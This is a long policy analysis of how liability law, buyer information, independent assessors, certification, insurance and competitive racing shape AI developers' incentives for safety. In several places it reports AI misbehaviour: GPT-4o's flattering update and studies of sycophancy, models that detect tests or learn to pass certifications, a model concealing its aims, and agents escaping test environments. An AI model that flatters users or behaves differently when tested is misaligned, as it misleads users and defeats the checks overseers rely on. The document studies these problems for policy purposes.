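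Some proposed laws would let victims collect damages from whichever liable company can pay. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer, unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Under the bill, courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, which generally means that a victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and they must divide the cost among themselves. The bill would also void contracts in which a frontier developer passes its liability to other businesses. The standard contracts largely do this now.

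### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts have begun to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead in May 2025, holding that the app could count as a product because the claim concerned defects in its design, not the ideas it expressed. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

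The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked proper warnings. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused the product. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the delusions of her son, who killed her. Adams was not the user, so her death is the kind of harm that customers have little reason to pay to prevent.

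OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued the company on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Consumer protection laws often let attorneys general seek penalties for misleading the public without proving what caused each injury, which is one of the main difficulties in the private suits.

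On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, aiming to prevent harm instead of compensating for it. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A court order to stop would work even against a company that could never pay for a catastrophe. But courts are usually very reluctant to stop an industry because of something that has not happened.

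### Europe's new rules

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves, much as the tribunal did in Air Canada's case.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, extends strict liability to software, including AI. A victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but does have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, as it may when the fault lies inside an AI model, a court can presume them, and the company then has to disprove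 them.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and personal data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses. The family of a patient who died because of a defective medical AI could therefore sue, but a business could not use the directive to recover money that the AI agent handling its invoices paid to the wrong supplier.

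Companies generally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they sold the product, although member states may remove this defence. It could matter a great deal for AI, because today's tests can't find the faults that researchers fear most. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A proposed companion law would have presumed AI operators to be at fault for a broad range of damage, as De Chiara and colleagues note, but the EU withdrew it.

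### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause but rejects this as a reason to avoid regulating them. The judgment-proof problem supports Marcus's view, since no company could pay for the largest harms.

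Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill about hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both. Stanciuc describes the test for developers as a failure to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care.

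The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further by making developers pay for harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for outsiders to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Trahan released it on 7 October as a discussion draft, a text for comment before a formal bill.

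Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a law that would let officials act before a model causes harm, whether or not its developer could pay for the damage. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, but without a published text it is unclear whether that would affect the state laws under which victims now sue.

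| Proposal | Standard for developers | Harm it covers | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Recklessness or reasonable limits, depending on the account | Hacking by AI agents | Introduced, 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Strict liability | Harm from AI agents | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Reasonable steps | Catastrophic risks | In negotiation, no text, mid-September 2026 |
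| AI LEAD Act | Product liability, including strict liability | Harm from AI systems generally | Introduced in 2025 |

The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would let victims bring product liability claims in federal court. Deployers could be liable for misusing or altering a system, but they could ask the court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Neither chamber appears to have voted on any of the four bills. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

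### The case for strict liability

Porcaro argues that American law already has a suitable category for advanced AI. Courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting, which remain very dangerous even when everyone takes care. In Porcaro's view, advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Courts usually exclude activities in common use, which is a difficulty because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. But only a few companies train frontier models or test agents that can break into other companies' systems, so a court could hold those companies strictly liable without extending the rule to every chatbot.

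Strict liability also requires courts to know less. In a negligence case, somebody has to name the precaution the developer should have taken. Developers know far more about their systems than judges or victims do, and the most useful precaution may be one that nobody has invented yet. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for it, because they pay for accidents regardless of how careful they were. Under negligence, they only have to meet the accepted standard of care, so they have less reason to do research that might raise it.

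Fairness is another argument for strict liability. When a careful developer's AI agent injures a stranger, either the developer or the stranger must bear the loss, and only the developer chose the risk and earned money from it. Ohm thinks existing law can do a good deal, but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

### The case against it

Kahn lists three drawbacks. The first is that strict liability might not work, and for catastrophes it can even work less well than negligence. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of Ball's $5 trillion disaster from 0.15% to 0.05%. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the $800 billion company only $0.8 billion on average, so the company would not buy it. Under negligence, the company would owe $1.2 billion on average without the safeguard and nothing with it, so it would buy the safeguard. Negligence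 loses this advantage if courts don't know the safeguard exists.

Strict liability could also reduce open-source AI. A developer that gives a model away has little revenue to pay for accidents, and might stop publishing its models. Some people would welcome that for the most dangerous models, but researchers and small companies would lose models they can inspect and adapt.

The third drawback is that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. If a developer has to pay for accidents wherever people use its model, it may prefer to offer legal or medical services itself, where it can control how the model works, instead of charging law firms and hospitals for access.

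Economists add that a developer doesn't collect all the benefits of its product, so making it pay for all the harm can lead it to withdraw a useful one. The agent that lost $5 million under strict liability might have given its customers $60 million in benefits beyond what they paid. Withdrawing it would spare the victims $40 million of expected harm but leave customers, victims and the developer $55 million worse off in total. The developer could avoid this by charging more to the customers who gained the most, if it could identify them.

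## What buyers cannot see, and how assessors and insurers price it

Liability costs a developer money only after something has gone wrong. Before that, a developer earns more from making a product carefully only if buyers can recognise a carefully made one. *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, explains what happens to a market when buyers can't judge quality, with used cars as its example.

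### Akerlof's result

Suppose owners value their cars at between $0 and $20,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Every sale could then benefit both sides, but only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $10,000, owners sell only the cars that are worth less than that to them. Those cars are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, owners keep the best of the remaining cars, and the average car on sale is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on sale is worth less than the price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

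The market for AI agents could fail in a similar way. Suppose half the agents on offer are careful and half are careless.

| | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer, per task | $100 | $40 |
| Cost to the developer, per task | $80 | $30 |

Buyers who can't tell the agents apart will pay at most the average value, $70. A careful developer loses $10 on every task at that price, so it leaves the market or stops being careful. Buyers then find only careless agents and pay at most $40. The average value covers a careful developer's cost of $80 per task only if at least two thirds of the agents on sale are careful.

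The problem is worse for AI than for used cars for two reasons. A car's owner can only sell the car they have, but a developer can save money by testing its next model less. The developer also may not know how safe its own model is. Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences can keep good products on the market. Developers' standard contracts do not guarantee accurate answers, and most AI for office work needs no licence, so buyers depend mainly on the developer's reputation.

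### What a trial can show

Buyers can judge an agent's capability quickly, because twenty tasks are usually enough to tell an agent that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time. Rare failures take far longer to find. If an agent completes n tasks without a serious failure, the buyer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 100 clean tasks, the true rate could still be 3%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks. At $5 a task for inference and $40 for checking, that trial would cost $1.35 million.

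Even a trial that long would miss a fault that appears only when a model doesn't detect a test. *The AI control gap* (Vellante, 2026) describes the result as a gap between what AI can do and what the evidence supports trusting it to do. A developer that spends an extra million dollars on capability can show the improvement in its next demonstration, but it would have almost nothing to show if it spent the money on preventing rare failures.

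### When users prefer the worse product

The buyers in Akerlof's used-car market would pay more for a good car if they could recognise one. But chatbot users may prefer the worse of two products even after trying both, if it flatters them (researchers call this flattery sycophancy).

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about a day.

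OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the fault. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the influence of its main measure, which had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new model, so OpenAI released it.

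OpenAI later admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also promised to block releases over behavioural faults even when A/B tests look good. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, raises a broader worry that developers who choose updates by A/B test will gradually select models that keep people coming back, whether or not those models help.

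Experiments support that worry. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

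In one of the team's three experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. People who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

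That experiment had no neutral model, so it compared flattery with disapproval, which few people enjoy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. In that study, 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled models, one that agreed with them, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering model, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging model were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

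In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a flattering model were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two teams share some members, so their results are not fully independent, but both found that flattery makes a product more attractive. Neither team measured what people would pay. A franker assistant might still find customers among people like the 45% who chose another model.

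Some of the harm also falls on people who never used the product and have no say in which model is used, such as the other person in a user's dispute. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to write to the other person in an imagined dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

### Assessors inside the companies

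Buyers who can't inspect a model themselves can rely on an outside assessor's inspection. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. This is meant to let METR see information Anthropic won't publish, such as details of its computing and training, and report what it concludes about the risks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors.

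| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Workspace, company equipment and internal tools | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Yes, without a company veto | Yes, independently |
| What the company can do | Require redactions of some sensitive information | Redact confidential information and request delays |

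*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) details METR's access, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

An early result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly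 what is missing but can't check METR's reasoning, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In September, before the access began, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence to be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Some years earlier, METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not mean to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

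The new access gives METR much more information, but Anthropic can still withdraw it. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to having examiners work inside a bank, but bank examiners answer to a government that can penalise the bank, and METR has no power to penalise Anthropic. On 29 September leading AI companies signed a White House accord that includes outside assessment, but Vellante points out that it creates no public authority with mandatory access or penalties.

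### Certificates for agents

METR's reports concern severe risks, but a company choosing an invoice agent mostly wants to know about ordinary mistakes. Certification is meant for that buyer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, reliability and the handling of private data, among other things. Its founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, describe in Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* how they combine the standard with periodic audits and insurance. An older international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, certifies how a company manages AI, so a company could meet it and still sell a faulty agent.

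The value of a certificate depends on how many bad products fail the test. In the example with careful and careless agents, suppose an assessor passes every careful agent and fails some of the careless ones. Buyers then pay the average value of the agents that passed.

| Careless agents caught | Careful share of those that pass | Price per task | Careful developer's profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
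| None | 50% | $70 | −$10 |
| 20% | 56% | $73 | −$7 |
| 50% | 67% | $80 | $0 |
| 60% | 71% | $83 | $3 |
| 90% | 91% | $95 | $15 |

A test that catches fewer than half of the careless agents doesn't keep careful developers in the market. If agents learn to recognise the test, the catch rate could fall towards zero while the certificate looks the same. A pass also applies only to the version the assessor tested, and developers change their models often.

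Careless developers can gain more from a certificate than careful ones. When the assessor catches 60% of careless agents, a careless agent that passes sells for $83 a task instead of $40, so its developer gains $43. A careful developer earns $3 by passing. If developers choose and pay their assessors, the careless ones have more reason to look for a lenient assessor.

Some proposals would have governments license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify AI developers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five of them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) criticises these proposals, comparing the arrangement with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies shopped around for the agency that would approve their securities. The government could revoke the licence of an organisation that grades too easily,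 but Weil replies that it would then need the expertise it was trying to avoid acquiring.

Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, to test their electrical goods, and this works reasonably well. Weil attributes this to customers, who demand honest tests because a faulty toaster would burn down their own house. An AI agent, however, could harm many people who never bought it. Underwriters Laboratories also had the backing of fire insurers when it began in 1894, and they lost money when it was wrong. Weil wants AI assessors to answer to insurers too.

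### Turning risk into a premium

An insurer starts with the claims it expects to pay and adds a percentage, called a loading, for its expenses, its profit, the capital it must hold and its own uncertainty:

**Premium = yearly chance of a claim × size of the claim × (1 + loading)**

Suppose a business that uses AI agents has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. An insurer covering that loss expects to pay $200,000 a year. With a loading of 50%, the premium is $300,000. An $80,000 monitoring system would halve the risk and so reduce the premium to $150,000, leaving the business $70,000 better off. If the insurer charged $300,000 with or without monitoring, the insured business would have little reason to buy the system.

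Insurance can also give small companies an incentive that liability alone does not. A business that owns only $1 million can't lose more than that, even if it is liable for $10 million (the judgment-proof problem). Without insurance, the monitoring system would therefore save the business just $10,000 a year on average. If the law required the business to insure the full $10 million, the system would pay for itself.

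This depends on the insurer knowing who has the monitoring system. If half of its customers have one and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge everybody about $225,000. The customers with monitoring then pay $75,000 more than their risk justifies, and some may drop their cover. If they do, the premium rises towards $300,000, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

Insurers can investigate risks that buyers cannot see and press their customers to reduce them. The Institute for Law & AI says insurers can require safety standards as a condition of cover, set premiums that reward safer practices, audit or directly monitor customers, and refuse to pay those who broke the rules. Weil adds that an insurer can charge more when it can't judge a system, so developers would pay extra for secrecy. The insurer would reassess the price after a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone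 download a model.

### The cover on offer

Few businesses can buy this kind of cover in large amounts. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a small specialist market.

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit per customer, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs below an agreed level | – |
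| Armilla | Hallucinations, inaccuracy, underperformance and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
| AIUC | AI agents | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI | – |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement and breaches of EU rules, but only for companies' own models | – |

OpenAI reportedly has insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle one copyright case, and is using its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can organise a company's reserves, but the parent still bears any loss that the captive doesn't pass on to another insurer.

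Ordinary insurers are preparing to exclude AI from the policies most businesses already have. CSIS cites a report from April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to add such exclusions. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unproven allegation could be enough to lose cover. An industry analysis compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance and found 90 of the 112 combinations excluded. The exceptions included cover for physical injury and property damage.

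Many older insurance policies don't mention AI and may still cover losses it causes, although their prices don't account for that risk. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that AI agents are becoming harder to insure because their capabilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability.

CSIS seems premature in calling insurance the most important regulator of AI use in the United States. It reasons that many businesses treat an uninsurable activity as forbidden. But some insurers with permission to exclude AI haven't done so, including AIG, which told CSIS's sources that it has no current plans to. Businesses have also kept buying AI, as Anthropic's twelvefold growth in revenue shows. The exclusions could matter more if they become standard when companies renew their policies.

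### Could insurers govern AI?

Supporters of insurance-led governance, including AIUC's founders in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, want standards, audits and insurance to reinforce each other. Insurers would require safeguards, auditors would check them, and insurers would learn from claims which ones worked. An insurer that set the wrong standard would lose its own money and so have reason to correct it quickly. Weil would make liability insurance compulsory for frontier developers, because they have little reason to insure against losses that would bankrupt them anyway.

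The most immediate obstacle is the lack of data. Insurers know roughly what a warehouse fire costs, but the AI losses that CSIS lists range from C$812 in the Air Canada case to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which gives them little idea of a typical claim. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of losses, and that they can set cautious prices when evidence is limited. They can also test an AI system thousands of times, which nobody can do with a hurricane, though tests reveal less about a model that detects it is being tested.

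Insurance against cyberattacks took about twenty years to mature, and it did little for security. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements unevenly, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed more attacks. Losing money on bad risks was evidently not enough to make these insurers good regulators. CSIS concludes that AI insurance needs what cyber insurance lacked, including a public database of incidents and licensed organisations that can check customers' safeguards.

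AI losses could also arrive all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will almost never see more than twenty, so $200 million is nearly always enough to cover them. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer faces a 1% yearly chance of owing $10 billion. The average yearly loss is $100 million in both cases. But an insurer that collected $150 million a year and saved all of it would need 67 years to build up $10 billion, and the failure has about an even chance of happening before then.

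The largest losses might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover, as Anthropic warned investors in the passage that Nolan quoted. That limit reduces the incentive for prevention as well as the money available for compensation. In the earlier invented example, the chance of $1 trillion in damage was one in a thousand each year. If an insurer can pay at most $10 billion, its expected payment is only $10 million a year. Before any loading, a safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the annual premium by $5 million, although it would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year.

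Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such risks, but argues that pricing ordinary losses still helps because better containment, security and monitoring reduce catastrophic losses too. This is plausible for an agent that breaks out of a test environment, since the same weakness could cause a small claim or a disaster. It is less convincing for a model that conceals its aims, because it might produce no claims until it did something catastrophic. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of the risks that insurers can't price, and make insurers disclose their risk assessments and pay for false ones.

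### The nuclear comparison

Private insurers in the 1950s would not fully insure nuclear power stations either. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a system that the United States still uses. Each operator buys the private insurance available, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country pays a share, up to a fixed amount per reactor. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion, which caps the operators' liability.

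Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that this cap helps victims receive money quickly but doesn't limit the harm an accident can do. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, nearly twelve times what the American system could pay. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the money runs out, so taxpayers may bear part of the risk.

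The shared layer would give each AI developer a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. If five frontier developers each had to contribute up to $20 billion after a catastrophe at any one of them, victims could collect up to $100 billion, though that is only a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. A developer that might owe $20 billion for a rival's mistake would have good reason to demand that the rival let inspectors in.

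CSIS doubts that the system would transfer easily to AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, and an accident at one is a single event. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and officials would have to decide which losses belonged to the same incident. Developers abroad, or anonymous users who modify a downloaded model, might never pay their share.

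Nuclear power also has a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so it doesn't rely on insurers to decide what is safe. The commission licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor shut down even if the operator's insurance is in order.

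## How competition between developers changes the calculation

No American agency has the standing power over AI training that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over reactors, so developers mostly decide for themselves how fast to go, and each watches the others. To see how much competitors affect a developer's pace, it helps to first consider a developer that has none.

### One decision-maker who counts everyone

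The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined a single decision-maker who cares about everyone equally and must choose how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by g, say 10%, and has a chance δ of killing everybody. The decision-maker should carry on as long as

**δ × v < g**

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, since official safety figures imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If δ is 1%, a year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings 10%, so it is worth having. If δ is 2%, it costs 12%, and the decision-maker should never start.

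As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. The AI should stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 if δ is 1%. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| Value of extra consumption | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of running it | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (γ = 1) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
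| Falls faster (γ = 2) | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| Falls faster still (γ = 3) | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

In the first row, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable if it makes the survivors 55 times richer. In the other two rows, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount of wellbeing. If AI cures diseases, however, the decision-maker can accept much larger risks, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. Jones made up the values of δ to illustrate the trade-off.

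A company that cares only about expected profit would use the same formula with different numbers. It would lose only its profits in a disaster, so its v is 1. If its profits grow by 10% a year, it would continue until the yearly risk of disaster reaches 10%, six times the level at which Jones's decision-maker would refuse to start. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in a single quarter, so a real developer's limit could be far higher.

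In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that somebody will build advanced AI and asked how much is worth spending to make it safer. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. How much of that to spend depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of money could remove, and assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest.

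| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, all giving no weight to future generations. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The assumed range for how much spending reduces the risk is a guess, since nobody knows how much safety a given amount of research produces.

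Even 1% of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. A profit-seeking developer would also have little reason to contribute. For the shareholders of a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of $15 billion. By Jones's measure, the same risk costs Americans about $34 trillion. The developer's share of catastrophic harm, b in the profit equation at the start, is therefore less than 0.05%.

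### Two firms in a race

That gap between private and social losses would exist even with only one developer. Competition adds a second problem, which *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; final version 2016) models. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and precautions slow a team down. The first to finish wins a prize, unless its AI causes a disaster that destroys everything. The risk of disaster depends on how careful the winner was.

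In a simplified version with invented figures, two equally skilled firms compete for $100 billion. A careful project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and a hasty one 30%. If both firms choose the same approach, each has an even chance of winning, but a hasty firm beats a careful one 75% of the time. The table shows one firm's expected payoff, depending on how much the loser gets from the winner's success.

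| Loser receives | Both careful | Hasty, against a careful rival | Careful, against a hasty rival | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $45 billion | $52.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $35 billion |
| Half as much as the winner | $67.5 billion | $63.75 billion | $48.75 billion | $52.5 billion |
| As much as the winner | $90 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | $70 billion |

If the loser gets nothing, a firm makes more money by being hasty, whatever its rival does. It makes $52.5 billion instead of $45 billion if the rival is careful, and $35 billion instead of $22.5 billion if the rival is hasty. So both firms are hasty and make $35 billion each, when they could have made $45 billion each by being careful. Their haste also raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 30%.

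If the loser gets half as much as the winner, each firm does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on whether the firms trust each other to be careful. If the loser gets as much as the winner, both firms are careful even without an agreement. Being hasty also becomes less profitable than being careful if skill matters more than speed. For example, if cutting precautions raised a firm's chance of winning to only 55%, a firm facing a careful rival would earn $38.5 billion by being hasty and $45 billion by being careful.

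In the full model, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A number e, for enmity, measures how much a team loses when a rival wins. It is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if the teams don't mind who wins. If everyone knows that the leader's capability is ahead by Δ, the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. A leader that is 0.2 ahead when e is 1 is therefore limited to a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

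Suppose the teams' capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 1 and the loser gets nothing. The average risk of disaster is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With two teams, the risk falls to 42% if the loser gets half as much as the winner. It falls to 23% if capabilities instead vary between 0 and 4, because the leader is usually further ahead. Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk, because teams that know they are evenly matched cut their precautions almost to nothing. If neither team knew its own capability or its rival's, the risk would be 50%, compared with 67% when both teams know both.

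Behind all these figures is a shared interest in safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the average payoff with n teams as

**(1/n) × safety + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − e) × safety**

where safety is the average chance of avoiding disaster. Every team would gain from a rule that made all of them safer. A windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, tries to get there by making it less important to win.

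### How much of the race comes from the prize

Armstrong and colleagues' model includes no dates or dollar amounts, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the forces in a race between three developers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but each developer also wants to finish first.

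Gan asks how much danger a month's delay has to remove before a developer accepts it. With N developers, the answer is

**Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

In the formula, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain.

| Reason to hurry | Formula | Size, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting: money now is worth more than money later | r | 0.25% |
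| Shared hazard: each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds | (N − 1)r | 0.5% |
| Contest: a lead takes the prize from somebody else | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |

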